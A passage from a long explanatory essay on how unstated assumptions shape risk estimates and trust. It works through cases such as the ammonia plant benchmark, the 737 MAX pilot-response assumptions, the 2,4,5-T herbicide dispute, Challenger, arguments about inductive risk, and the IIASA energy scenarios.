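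The estimates of harm varied as well. The teams calculated how far from the plant the gas would reach 6,200 parts per million, a concentration that kills about 1% of people within half an hour. For a ruptured ship's tank, their estimates ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. A major reason was that nobody knew much about what happens when refrigerated ammonia spills onto water, and the teams' assumptions about how much would evaporate varied from 8% to 60%.

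For the large refrigerated tank, the distances ranged from 250 metres to almost 5 kilometres, mainly because the teams interpreted "catastrophic rupture" differently. Some assumed that the entire contents would escape into the air at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank would break but the concrete wall around it would hold. One team assumed that 40% of the roof would fail.

The coordinators then fixed several of the plant assumptions, such as the length of pipe and the number of deliveries, and the teams recalculated their frequencies. The table gives the highest estimate divided by the lowest for five of the eleven accidents.

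| Accident | First estimates | With common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| Four-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| Ship unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 600 |
| Truck unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Truck tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |

A few assumptions about length and use had caused nearly all of the disagreement over the two pipes. Estimates for four of the eleven accidents still differed by a factor of more than 100, and the spread for the truck tank grew because one team's estimate rose by a factor of more than 600. Lauridsen and colleagues are therefore too favourable when they describe the remaining differences as basically one to two orders of magnitude (a factor of 10 to 100), with the truck arm as the exception.

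One team divided the truck arm accident into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves, a flange is defective, or somebody connects the flanges badly. General failure data existed only for a breaking arm, so the team used its own judgement for the other three causes, which dominated its result. Lauridsen and colleagues call the estimate exceptionally pessimistic. It may be, but comparing the teams' estimates can't establish whether this team exaggerated the three causes or the others gave them too little weight. The other teams' agreement is weak evidence that they were right, because analysts who use similar data can all leave out the same thing.

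The benchmark can reveal an assumption only where the teams differed, so anything all seven took for granted had no effect on the spread. It may also overstate how much teams disagree in ordinary practice. Lauridsen and colleagues attribute some of the first-round differences to the teams' limited contact with plant staff and to an ambiguous description of the accidents. A team working for the plant could have asked staff for missing details, such as the length of the pipe.

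Model builders have to realise that an assumption matters before they can examine it. Lauridsen and colleagues mention an earlier European exercise on system reliability in which each team gave an error range around its own figures. These ranges were much narrower than the differences between the teams' figures. The analysts had allowed for uncertainty within their own approach, but not for the possibility that competent colleagues would approach the problem differently.

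### Seventy-three analyses of one dataset

In the ammonia project, analysts had to find their own failure rates and interpret an unfamiliar plant. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, removed much of that freedom. They gave 161 researchers in 73 teams the same survey data from many countries. Each team tested the hypothesis that more immigration reduces public support for social policies. Although this was social science, the task was similar to risk assessment because the researchers had to build a statistical model and report a number.

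*The replication crisis* (2022), a news report on the study, charts conflicting results from 1,253 statistical models. Some show a negative effect, some a positive one, and others no effect clearly different from zero.

Breznau and colleagues recorded every decision they could identify in each team's work and checked how well these decisions predicted the results. More than 95% of the variation in the numerical results remained unexplained. In the 2021 preprint of *Observing Many Researchers*, whose figures predate publication, 107 recorded decisions explained at most 2.6% of the variation in the size of the effect and 10% of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

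Some of the other 95% probably comes from choices that nobody recorded, but recorded choices can also have effects that the statistics miss. For example, dropping a country might raise the result in one model and lower it in another, depending on the other choices in each model, so that its average effect across all the models is close to zero. Such combinations are hard to separate because, according to the preprint, every model was unique. The study therefore shows that a list of decisions may not be enough to explain a result, but it doesn't show how much of the remainder came from hidden assumptions.

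The ammonia teams' results were easier to explain, at least for the pipes, partly because the arithmetic is simple. The expected number of pipe breaks is roughly a failure rate multiplied by length and time in use, so doubling the length roughly doubles the expected number of breaks. The coordinators also changed the assumptions and had the teams recalculate, whereas Breznau and colleagues looked for patterns in choices their teams had already made. Recalculating tests more directly whether an assumption caused a difference.

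### Unaware, too obvious, or left out for a reason

An assumption may be missing from a report because the author was unaware of it, thought it too obvious to state, or had a reason to leave it out. The report looks the same in each case, so finding out which explanation is right requires evidence from outside the report.

The fault-tree experiments are the best evidence that people can simply be unaware of their assumptions. The participants had no apparent motive for ignoring ignition faults, and the instructions had warned them that the list was probably incomplete. *The Brighton declaration* (Webber, Mytton and colleagues, 2014), a statement by British researchers who model chronic diseases, warns that the people who build a model may not recognise its implicit assumptions as assumptions.

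Asking model builders about their assumptions may not reveal the ones they hold unconsciously. Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues (2025) expected this problem when they interviewed 22 people who work on machine learning (software that learns patterns from data) for *Talking About the Assumption in the Room*. They therefore also asked the participants to comment on passages from the documentation of three language models.

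An interviewer could do something similar with the pump engineer by mentioning the flood and seeing whether she changes her estimate. If she is surprised and raises her estimate, she probably hadn't considered the flood. If she answers at once that the room has a flood door, she had considered it but not written it down. Her memory is only a rough guide because analysts don't know everything that influences their choices, as Kloprogge and colleagues point out.

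When a model builder leaves an assumption unstated because it seems obvious, colleagues with the same training should be able to state it readily, but outsiders may not know it exists. Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2022), in *Is there an Ethical Operational Research?*, give an example from their own profession, which builds mathematical models to help clients decide. An analyst who scores options on cost and safety and adds up the scores has assumed that a large enough saving can make up for a loss of safety. Decision analysts learn this as part of the method, but clients may accept such assumptions without realising how much a different one would change the recommendation.

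The ammonia teams' use of "catastrophic rupture" looks like an example. Each team had a specific event in mind, but a reader from another team would have pictured a different one. Mothilal and colleagues found that practitioners record assumptions vaguely, so even the ones they discuss at work can disappear before the final report.

Analysts sometimes leave assumptions out for innocent reasons. Lauridsen and colleagues didn't publish the ammonia teams' detailed reports, partly because these referred to confidential documents. Other analysts run out of time or space. Some may leave assumptions out because they want a particular answer. Webber and colleagues say their field's difficulties include a perception that modellers hide assumptions or choose them to support a result.

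Records from the time are the strongest evidence that a model's author knew about an assumption. The Castle Bravo planners had a scientist's report of possible fallout from the upper cloud, so they knew about the possibility. The report doesn't prove that they meant to mislead anyone, because they also thought the matter had no practical importance.

Forgetting a cause of failure always lowers the calculated risk, so an honest but forgetful analyst will make a plant look safer than it is. If every omission in a company's assessment favors its plant, that is therefore weaker evidence of a motive than a critic may think. A better test is to compare many analysts' results with their beliefs or interests. Breznau and colleagues did this for beliefs and found that researchers' prior beliefs and expectations barely predicted their results. Motive therefore seems to explain little of the variation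 in results in that study, though none of the researchers was assessing an employer's plant.

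## Assumptions about people, organisations and values

The analysts of the new cooling system assumed that operators would never isolate a leak. This is a social premise, an assumption about how people or organisations will behave. Most technical estimates for equipment that people operate contain at least one. If the equipment fails at a rate f, and the people in charge fail to correct the fault with probability h, harm follows at the rate f × h, so doubling h raises the risk as much as doubling f. Engineers can usually measure f by running the equipment, but they often take h from a manual, which describes what people are supposed to do.

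### Safe under the correct conditions

During the 1970s, British farm workers complained that weedkillers, mainly 2,4,5-T, were making them ill. This herbicide, used on brush and woody weeds, can contain dioxin, a highly toxic by-product of its manufacture. The sociologist Brian Wynne used the dispute to show how a scientific committee can rely on unexamined assumptions about working life. He and Scott Lash summarise the case in their introduction to Beck's *Risk Society* (1992), a book on how modern societies deal with the dangers they create.

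The government asked its advisory committee on pesticides to investigate. Most of the members were toxicologists, so they turned to the published laboratory research, and they concluded that there was no risk. The workers came back with a thicker file of medical cases, which the committee dismissed as anecdotal. After more public objections, the committee still said there was no risk, as long as manufacturers made the herbicide and workers used it under the correct conditions.

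The condition about use is a claim about farms, and the workers knew more about farms than the committee did. A farmers' representative called the correct conditions "Cloud-cuckoo-land from behind the laboratory bench". The workers knew that the instructions had often worn off or gone missing, the right sprayers were often unavailable and protective clothing was often inadequate. People in a hurry also sprayed in unsuitable weather.

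Both sides could accept the toxicology because it covered only part of the question:

P(harm) = P(harm | correct use) P(correct use) + P(harm | incorrect use) P(incorrect use)

Suppose, for illustration, that a season's spraying harms one worker in a million with correct use and one in a thousand without it. A toxicologist who assumes correct use would estimate the risk at one in a million. A worker who sees correct use on half the farms would estimate it at about one in 2,000, which is 500 times higher, from the same toxicology. A survey of a hundred farms might bring the two estimates together, but more experiments on rats would not. Peter Walker, the agriculture minister, told Parliament that his department did no research of its own into the herbicide's effects on farm workers (Hansard, 1982). It left the committee to review other people's studies.

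The workers knew more than the committee about how often people met the conditions, but they couldn't establish whether the herbicide had caused their illnesses. Some people who spray fields will fall ill anyway, so a file of cases with no comparison group can't show the cause. The workers could also say little about the condition on manufacture, because small variations in the factory process determine how much dioxin forms. The committee therefore had good reason to discount the file as proof of harm, but not to ignore what the workers knew about spraying.

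Lash and Wynne side with the workers and give no figures for how often conditions failed. Their account establishes that the committee's conclusion depended on a social premise, but not that the herbicide hurt anyone. They also endorse the broader claim that the size of a physical risk depends directly on the quality of social relations. That goes too far if it means that only social relations matter, because careless handling can't make a harmless chemical poisonous. But when the danger depends on the dose, working practices matter because they largely determine the dose. With nobody discussing those practices, the two sides argued about whether the workers were irrational and the scientists corrupt.

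### The pilots in Boeing's safety assessment

The British committee mentioned its premise about farm workers only after repeated objections. Boeing wrote down its main premise about pilots at the start but still missed part of what that premise involved.

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push its nose up when the wings meet the oncoming air at a steep angle. Boeing therefore added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed a steep angle, MCAS moved the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but a high reading from either one could trigger MCAS. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels, but if the sensor still showed a steep angle five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabilizer again.

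Boeing's engineers knew that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't, and they had to rate how serious that would be. The rating determines how rare the manufacturer must make the failure. The table shows the requirements in current US rules and the failure rates that engineers usually attach to them.

| Rating | How rare the failure must be | Usual limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
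| Hazardous | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Extremely improbable, and never the result of a single failure | 1 in a billion |

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, reported in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing had rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major, meaning that it might reduce the pilots' control or add to their work. Boeing based this rating on the assumption that pilots would readily recognise the problem and could counter it by moving the controls in the ordinary way, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls and would follow the emergency procedure they had memorised. Boeing made the same assumptions for all its models, and they matched guidance from the Federal Aviation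 Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft.

The rating implies a number for the pilots. It allows about one unintended activation in 100,000 flight hours. If every crew that responds wrongly loses the aircraft, and the limit for catastrophes is one in a billion hours, then the probability h of a wrong response must satisfy

h ≤ 10⁻⁹ / 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁴

At most one crew in 10,000 could get it wrong, but Boeing did not have to state or defend such a figure in its assessment. A joint FAA and industry study had warned in 2002 that there was no method for estimating how likely human error was with a particular design.

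Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator. Its engineers moved the stabilizer as MCAS would have, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the controls grow heavier and watched the nose drop. Boeing told the NTSB that it was interested in the response regardless of the cause, so it did not simulate any cause. But a faulty angle sensor also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn that the wings are about to lose lift, and triggers alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagree. The test pilots faced none of this. The explicit assumption that pilots would respond promptly therefore depended on a hidden one, that nothing else would be competing for their attention.

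On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. One sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the other throughout the flight. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes, and the crew countered each push until the final few, which they only partly reversed. A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After MCAS had activated several times, their captain used the cutout switches, which disconnect the stabilizer's motor. When he switched the motor back on, the problem returned, so he disconnected the motor again and flew on by hand.

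An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Its sensors disagreed by 59 degrees. The crew apparently did use the cutout switches, but the aircraft was already badly out of balance and they had to keep pulling on the controls. The flight data suggest that the motor was on again about half a minute before the crash, and MCAS activated once more.

All three crews acted, but none responded as Boeing had assumed. Boeing expected pilots to recognise continuous stabilizer movement as a runaway. But MCAS moved the stabilizer in bursts of about ten seconds, pausing whenever the pilots corrected it, so the fault must have looked less like the one they had learned about.

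If each crew had only a one in 10,000 chance of failing, the chance of two or more losses in three flights would be about three in 100 million. This calculation overstates the case against the one in 10,000 figure, because investigators studied these flights after two of them had crashed, and other crews may have handled the same fault unnoticed. But there would need to have been about 20,000 such flights for two losses to match a failure rate of one in 10,000.

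In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted the FAA to have Boeing reassess the MAX, taking into account every alert that could accompany a failure, and change the design, procedures or training where necessary. The FAA should require the same of other manufacturers for their large passenger aircraft, and tell foreign regulators about the problem. It should also develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots and write those methods into its rules. The NTSB also recommended that the FAA set standards for cockpit systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first, and then require such systems.

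### What US certification now requires

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a binding rule, standardised the criteria manufacturers use to assess the systems on large passenger aircraft, including flight controls. Manufacturers must give pilots the information they need to correct an unsafe condition in time, and must design the controls and warnings to minimise crew errors. Similar duties were already in force when Boeing designed the MAX, so protection depends more on how manufacturers check their assumptions than on the rule's wording.

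The accompanying guidance, the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, covers designs that are safe only if the crew acts. The manufacturer should verify that the system gives a warning, and that the crew will recognise it and can reasonably be expected to act correctly in time. This means consulting pilots and specialists in human performance, reviewing experience from service, and considering what would happen if the crew did the wrong thing or nothing. If the crew can't be relied on, the manufacturer should change the task or the system.

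The same guidance states that numerical estimates of crew error are not currently feasible. Once the specialists judge that a warning is recognisable and the workload acceptable, the manufacturer may assume that the pilots will take the required action, which sets h to zero in the notation used above. This zero is better supported than an untested one, but it hides the difference between a response that fails once in a hundred times and one that fails once in a million.

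The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 had already changed what manufacturers must disclose. According to an FAA document on the Act, they must submit safety critical information when they apply for approval of a new or amended design. The FAA's *N 8110.120* also requires them to report any later discovery, or change in the design or analysis, that would materially alter the submission. Later reports matter because assumptions can go out of date during development. For example, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds partway through the MAX project, then repeated its simulator evaluation and kept the rating.

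Work on assumptions about pilots has been slower. GAMA (2023), a review by the General Aviation Manufacturers Association, still listed assumptions about flight crews, pilot response time and the choice of representative pilots as topics needing recommendations. Broderick reported in *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* that the FAA aimed to revise its guidance on pilot reaction times by the end of 2025.

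An expert committee had proposed that manufacturers give airlines the assumptions in their safety assessments and use the airlines' experience to check them. The FAA (2022) lists this among the recommendations it was considering. An airline needs to know how much time an assessment allows pilots before it can report that its own pilots take longer. Sharing assumptions in this way would also have helped in the herbicide dispute.

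### How organisations come to share a premise

In AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019), NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt attributes the assumption about pilots to both Boeing and the FAA. The FAA's guidance permitted it, Boeing used it on every model, and the FAA then approved assessments that matched its own guidance. When an assumption passes between two organisations in this way, it can look as if both have checked it.

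The British sociologist Barry Turner studied such premises in *Man-made Disasters* (1978), using official accident inquiry reports. He argued that disasters have an incubation period, often several years long, during which events accumulate that conflict with an organisation's beliefs about danger. People overlook these events or explain them away until one of them sets off the disaster and the beliefs collapse.

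One of his cases was the rail crash at Hixon, in Staffordshire, in 1968. British Rail had installed an automatic level crossing where a train could arrive 24 seconds after the warning began. A road transporter carrying a 120-ton transformer needed about a minute to cross. The designers relied on the drivers of slow loads to telephone the signalman first, but neither the transporter's crew nor their police escort did. A train hit the transporter and 11 people died. Turner called people like this crew "strangers". A safety system depends on their behaviour, but its designers can't train them and know little about them. British farm workers were strangers to the pesticides committee in much the same way.

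Turner also examined the disaster at Aberfan, in Wales, where a tip of coal waste slid onto a village school in 1966 and killed 144 people, 116 of them children. Local people had complained about the tips for years, and the borough council had written to the National Coal Board about the danger to the school. The industry thought of mining accidents as happening underground. In this and other cases, Turner saw organisations concentrate on a danger they understood and assume that outsiders who raised a different one didn't know enough to be worth hearing.

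In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the American sociologist Diane Vaughan described a related process inside a single programme. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, past the rubber rings meant to seal it. According to the original design, hot gas should never have damaged the rings. When engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they investigated, calculated that the seal could survive much more, and classed the risk as acceptable. They did the same after later flights, including some that caused worse damage. Each decision made the next departure from the design look ordinary, a process Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance.

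The engineers stated their calculations and defended them at formal reviews, but reviewers paid less attention to the premise that future launches would resemble past ones. The coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and *Challenger* took off at about 36°F (2°C). The night before, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching below 53°F because cold might stiffen the rings. NASA's managers objected that the data didn't show a clear effect of temperature, since one of the damaged flights had been warm. The company's managers then withdrew the advice.

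The discussion that night concentrated on flights with damaged rings. The presidential commission on the accident later added the flights without damage. All four launches below 65°F (18°C) had damage, compared with three of about twenty warmer launches. If the seven damaged flights had been a random selection from the 23 with inspected boosters, they would have included all four of the coldest only about once in 250 times. The participants had tacitly treated flights without damage as irrelevant, so they missed the best evidence they had.

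### Does hindsight create the pattern?

That calculation illustrates the main objection to both books, which is that they rely on hindsight. Nobody chose 65°F as the dividing line before the accident, and a line drawn after looking at the data can be placed wherever it separates the data best. Baruch Fischhoff, who later worked on the fault-tree experiments, showed in 1975 that people who know an outcome judge it to have been more predictable than people who don't. Investigators know which memos mattered, but the engineers had to pick them out from many others before the accident.

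Another weakness of Turner's method is that he studied only organisations that had disasters. Suppose that unexplained anomalies had built up before every disaster, but that 90% of organisations without a disaster also have them. Finding anomalies would then raise the odds of a disaster by a factor of only 1/0.9, or about 1.1. The inquiry reports can't supply the true percentage, because governments hold inquiries only into accidents that happened.

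Vaughan's research partly answers this. She first suspected that NASA's managers had broken safety rules under pressure to launch. She then read the documents in chronological order and concluded that the managers had mostly followed the rules. Someone who simply inferred blame from the outcome would have been unlikely to reach that conclusion. Seven years after her book, the shuttle *Columbia* broke up because foam from its fuel tank had punctured a wing. Foam had come off on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The *Columbia* investigators recognised the pattern Vaughan had described before the accident, although they too started from a disaster.

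Warnings written before an accident are the best protection against hindsight bias. For example, in their 2002 study, sixteen years before the Lion Air crash, the FAA and the industry said that manufacturers needed better ways to determine and validate how people respond to failures. The study didn't predict which aircraft would have problems. Turner's and Vaughan's books can't do that either, and they are more useful for deciding what to ask an organisation than for estimating how likely it is to have an accident.

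### How much evidence is enough

NASA's managers wanted evidence that a cold launch would be dangerous. They could instead have asked for evidence that it would be safe, and because the data were so uncertain, this choice almost determined the answer. How much evidence to demand, and for which conclusion, depends on what would happen if the conclusion were wrong. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, where "inductive risk" means the risk of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

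*The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Richard Rudner, 1953) argues that scientists make value judgements as part of their work. Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be, and that judging this seriousness is a value judgement. For example, we should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

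The argument becomes exact if both kinds of mistake have a cost. Let p be the probability that a herbicide is harmful. A regulator who bans it pays C(false alarm) if it is harmless, and one who allows it pays C(miss) if it is harmful. The expected cost of a ban is (1 − p) × C(false alarm), and that of no ban is p × C(miss). Banning is cheaper when

p × C(miss) > (1 − p) × C(false alarm)

which rearranges to

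p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, so the regulator should act on a 10% chance of harm. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.01, and losing a shuttle is surely more than 99 times as bad as postponing a launch by a few days.

The formula assigns no loss to a correct decision, so C(miss) should include only the harm that a ban would have prevented. It also puts both kinds of loss on one scale and adds them up regardless of who bears them. A needless ban on 2,4,5-T would have cost farmers and manufacturers money, while a mistaken approval would have harmed farm workers' health. Two people who agreed on p and the consequences could choose different thresholds because they weighed these losses differently.

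By the same formula, someone who refuses to act until p reaches 0.95 is treating a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a miss. Here p is the probability that the substance is harmful, which is different from statistical significance. A result is significant at the 5% level if data at least as extreme would turn up at most 5% of the time were the substance harmless. *Science, Politics, and the Renegotiation of Expertise at EPA* (Jasanoff, 1992) describes how American courts rejected a demand for near certainty. In a 1976 case on air pollution, a federal appeals court held that agencies are "not limited to scientific fact, to 95% certainties". The same court later let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate a pesticide on substantial but inconclusive evidence that it caused cancer.

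The EPA suspended most uses of 2,4,5-T in 1979, citing a study of miscarriages in Oregon. By July of that year, the British committee had advised ministers on the same study (Hansard, 1979), and Britain continued to allow the herbicide. The two sides may have applied different thresholds to the same evidence, but they may also have disagreed about p, because many scientists thought the Oregon study was badly flawed.

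### Can analysts leave the values to someone else?

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to others. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor deciding whether to vaccinate a child needs more assurance than a vet deciding whether to vaccinate a monkey, so no single verdict of "safe" can suit both. If scientists report a probability instead, the doctor and the vet can each apply their own threshold.

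Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that to report a probability of 0.1, a scientist must accept the hypothesis that the probability is 0.1, which raises the same problem again. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of belief is not the same as accepting a statement about it, just as a person can be fairly sure it will rain without first establishing how sure she is. Jeffrey seems right on this narrow point, but how an analyst arrives at the number is a harder problem for him.

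In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas moved the argument to that earlier stage. Her main case was research on whether dioxin, the contaminant in 2,4,5-T, causes cancer in rats. Pathologists judged which slides of rat livers showed tumours, and groups of experts who examined the same slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990 reached different counts. Dioxin looks more dangerous if pathologists count borderline slides as tumours, and safer if they don't. Researchers then choose a level of statistical significance and a rule for extrapolating from the high doses given to rats to the low doses that people receive. Each choice trades the risk of overstating the danger against the risk of understating it, before anyone calculates a probability.

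This doesn't entitle a pathologist to see whatever she wants in the slides. In a later book, Douglas argued that values may help decide how much evidence is enough but may not serve as evidence themselves. If a ban would be expensive, the pathologist has a reason to check the slides again, but no reason to believe that they show healthy tissue. This distinction is clear in principle but hard to enforce in a laboratory, where an outsider sees only the final count.

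Gregor Betz's *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013) defends analysts' neutrality more carefully. Betz argued that an analyst can hedge when a choice is uncertain. The pathologist can report that between 10 and 20 slides show tumours, and an analyst with two plausible extrapolation rules can report both results. Someone who keeps widening the range or adding conditions will eventually reach a claim beyond reasonable doubt, with a chance of error too small for anyone's values to matter.

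Hedging would have improved many of the estimates in the earlier sections. If an ammonia team had reported a range covering all seven teams' assumptions, it would not have misled anyone about how precise its estimate was. But the pesticides committee also hedged, by stating in the end that the herbicide was safe under the correct conditions. That statement may well have been beyond reasonable doubt, but it gave the farm workers almost no information about their own risk. Betz can fairly reply that the committee had done its job and that the minister was responsible for finding out whether the conditions held. This arrangement works only if the minister realises that the conditions still need to be checked.

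Jeffrey's proposal also works only if someone can produce a probability. For pilots, FAA guidance is that specialists should judge whether the crew's response is acceptable, because the FAA does not think the probability can be estimated. In doing so, the specialists accept or reject a hypothesis, as in Rudner's original argument, and must decide how sure they need to be.

Even when analysts can calculate a probability, values can enter through the model they build, because the probability P(A|K) depends on the background knowledge K. An engineer who leaves floods out of the pump calculation has in effect accepted that floods are too rare to matter. She can't include every possible cause, and where she stops depends on how serious the consequences of an omission might be and how much time she has. Jasanoff gives examples from the EPA, whose staff had to decide how to measure a rat's exposure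 to formaldehyde or an exercising person's exposure to ozone. In ordinary research, scientists would have settled such questions among themselves over time, but the agency often had to choose before they agreed. Its opponents then accused it of letting policy bias its science.

An assumption is value-laden if choosing it depends on preferences, interests or training as well as evidence, so it need not be political. Kloprogge and colleagues score how value-laden assumptions are, and the influences they count include an analyst's discipline, her view of what makes good knowledge and practical limits, as well as social and political factors. For example, an engineer who omits floods because her textbook does is making a value-laden assumption, even though she isn't favouring anyone.

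The replies therefore succeed in part. Jeffrey gives analysts a good reason to report a probability instead of a verdict whenever they have one, and Betz a good reason to show the range. Neither reply removes the choices made in building the model. Some of those choices will not affect the result, but it matters who makes the ones that do. Intemann (2024), in *Value transparency and promoting warranted trust in science communication*, points out that scientists have no special expertise in social or ethical values, so they risk exceeding their competence when such values shape their results. She recommends that they disclose the value judgements likely to matter to the people using their work. However, analysts can disclose only the judgements they know they have made. Experiments have tested how such disclosures affect trust.

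## What hidden assumptions do to trust

Disclosure matters for trust because readers may otherwise find the assumption for themselves. In the usual account, people rely on a figure and then learn that it rested on an assumption nobody had told them about. They infer that the analysts either didn't know about it, which suggests incompetence, or knew and kept quiet, which suggests concealment. They then rely less on the figure, and perhaps on everything else from the same source.

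How strongly people draw that inference depends on what they expect of a good analyst. Suppose the pump engineer's neighbours think that one engineer in five is careless or dishonest, and that such engineers leave an important assumption out of 60% of their reports. If the neighbours believe that good engineers do this in only 5% of reports, one discovered omission should raise their probability that this engineer is a bad one from 20% to

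(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 75%

A retired engineer might know that good colleagues do it in half of their reports. By the same calculation, her estimate would rise only from 20% to 23%. A discovery that shocks the public can therefore have little effect on trust within the profession.

When a hidden assumption comes to light, there are usually other factors that could have reduced trust even if the analysts had disclosed everything. The forecast may have been wrong, people may already have distrusted the source, or they may dislike the policy that the figure supports.

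### The IIASA energy scenarios

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Between 1973 and 1980 it spent more than 225 person-years studying the world's energy supply. *Energy in a Finite World* (1981), its report on this work, described a high-growth and a low-growth scenario up to 2030. Wolf Häfele, who led the programme, drew what he called robust conclusions from the scenarios, including that the world needed fast breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they use. The scenarios supposedly came from a loop of computer models for energy demand, supply and investment, which analysts ran repeatedly until the results were consistent.

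Bill Keepin came to IIASA in 1981 to work on its energy models and ended up investigating them. *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios* (Keepin, 1983) showed that he could get nearly the same projections straight from the inputs, without running the models. For example, the analysts had set a maximum for coal production in the region that included Western Europe and Japan, and the model's projected production followed that maximum for fifty years.

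He also found that the breeder reactor owed its large role to a 2% cost advantage that the analysts had assumed would begin 25 years later. The supply model picked the cheapest combination of technologies. If one reactor costs 98 and another costs 100, such a model builds the cheaper one up to some limit. If the cheaper reactor's cost rises by 3%, the model switches to the other. Nobody in 1983 could know reactor costs 25 years ahead that precisely. Early tests had revealed the problem, but the final reports didn't cite them.

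In a companion paper, *Models, Muddles and Megapolicies* (Wynne, 1983), Brian Wynne, the sociologist who studied the herbicide dispute, explains that he at first found Keepin's results only mildly interesting. He changed his mind when defenders of the study told Keepin that everybody in the field already knew the models did very little. Wynne checked this claim against the study's own publications, which gave the models a central role, and against the reactions of other experts, some of whom were surprised. Like the retired engineer in the calculation above, the defenders expected a lot of informal judgement in such work, so finding it didn't trouble them, but the study's readers had no reason to expect it.

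In *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios?*, Häfele and Rogner (1984) replied that the models' purpose was to keep many assumptions consistent. They said they had never claimed that the loop was formally closed, and they considered the informal judgements between models "a virtue, not a vice". They also found an error in Keepin's work. He had reported that nuclear power would disappear from the North American low scenario if it cost 16% more and the limit on coal rose by 7%, but his calculation had raised the coal limit for 2030 by almost 40%.

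Häfele and Rogner then ran the model with a 7% rise, and some nuclear power remained. But their results support Keepin more than they acknowledged. Breeder output in 2030 fell from 301 to 37 gigawatt-years per year, a drop of nearly 90%, and total nuclear output fell by two-thirds. The drop in breeder output took only a 16% cost increase and a slightly higher coal limit, and a 16% error would have been ordinary in a cost forecast for 2030.

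Forecast error doesn't explain the criticism well. Schrattenholzer (1992), a former member of the team that produced the scenarios, compared them with later events in *The IIASA Scenarios of 1981 Compared with the IEW Results of 1992*. The low scenario had followed the world's actual energy use closely up to 1990, and its nuclear figures for the 1980s were not too high. Its nuclear projection for 2020 was at least three times the median of forecasts made around 1992, but nobody could have observed that error in 1983. The high scenario already looked too high in 1983, so forecast error may have contributed a little. Even so, Schrattenholzer noted that authors were still citing the study as a bad example about a decade after its publication.

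Dislike of the policy is harder to rule out as a cause of the lost trust. Häfele and Rogner thought the real issue was the old controversy over "soft versus hard energy paths", which set small-scale renewable sources and conservation against large power stations. Keepin took no side on energy policy, and anyone could repeat his calculations, but opponents of nuclear power had an obvious reason to spread them. The evidence of lost trust is also limited to what other analysts wrote, and ministers or the public may have thought differently.

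The loss of trust could affect people who had hidden nothing. Keepin stressed that many of the more than 140 scientists who worked on the study had little or no part in the scenarios, and that a good number disagreed with them. Wynne warned that overselling the models could also discredit the sound parts of the programme.

### A statistician accuses his institute

In January 1999 Hans de Kwaadsteniet, a statistician at the Dutch National Institute for Public Health and the Environment (RIVM), wrote in the newspaper *Trouw* that the institute's annual report on the environment gave figures that looked more accurate than they were. Too many came from computer models that the institute hadn't rigorously compared with measurements, mostly because detailed enough measurements didn't exist. He warned of the danger of living in an "imaginary world". *Trouw* also interviewed him and ran a front-page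 headline saying that the institute lied and deceived. RIVM suspended him.

His argument supported a milder conclusion than the headline, namely that the institute had not made clear enough to readers how much its figures depended on untested models. Analysts can do this without meaning to deceive anyone. But *Trouw* alleged deception in its headline, so its readers didn't have to work out for themselves whether they were looking at incompetence or concealment.

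Suspicion soon spread to other institutions. Days after de Kwaadsteniet appeared on television, the broadcaster VPRO aired a discussion of research done for the government in general, including a tendency to overestimate benefits and underestimate costs. The lower house of parliament, the Tweede Kamer (1999), debated the institute's figures after a committee meeting on 11 February. RIVM had outsiders review its main models that year, and in October it held a forum on how scientists and policymakers communicate about uncertainty. It later commissioned guidance on the subject, and its staff worked with Maastricht University to examine how its earlier forecasts had dealt with uncertainty.

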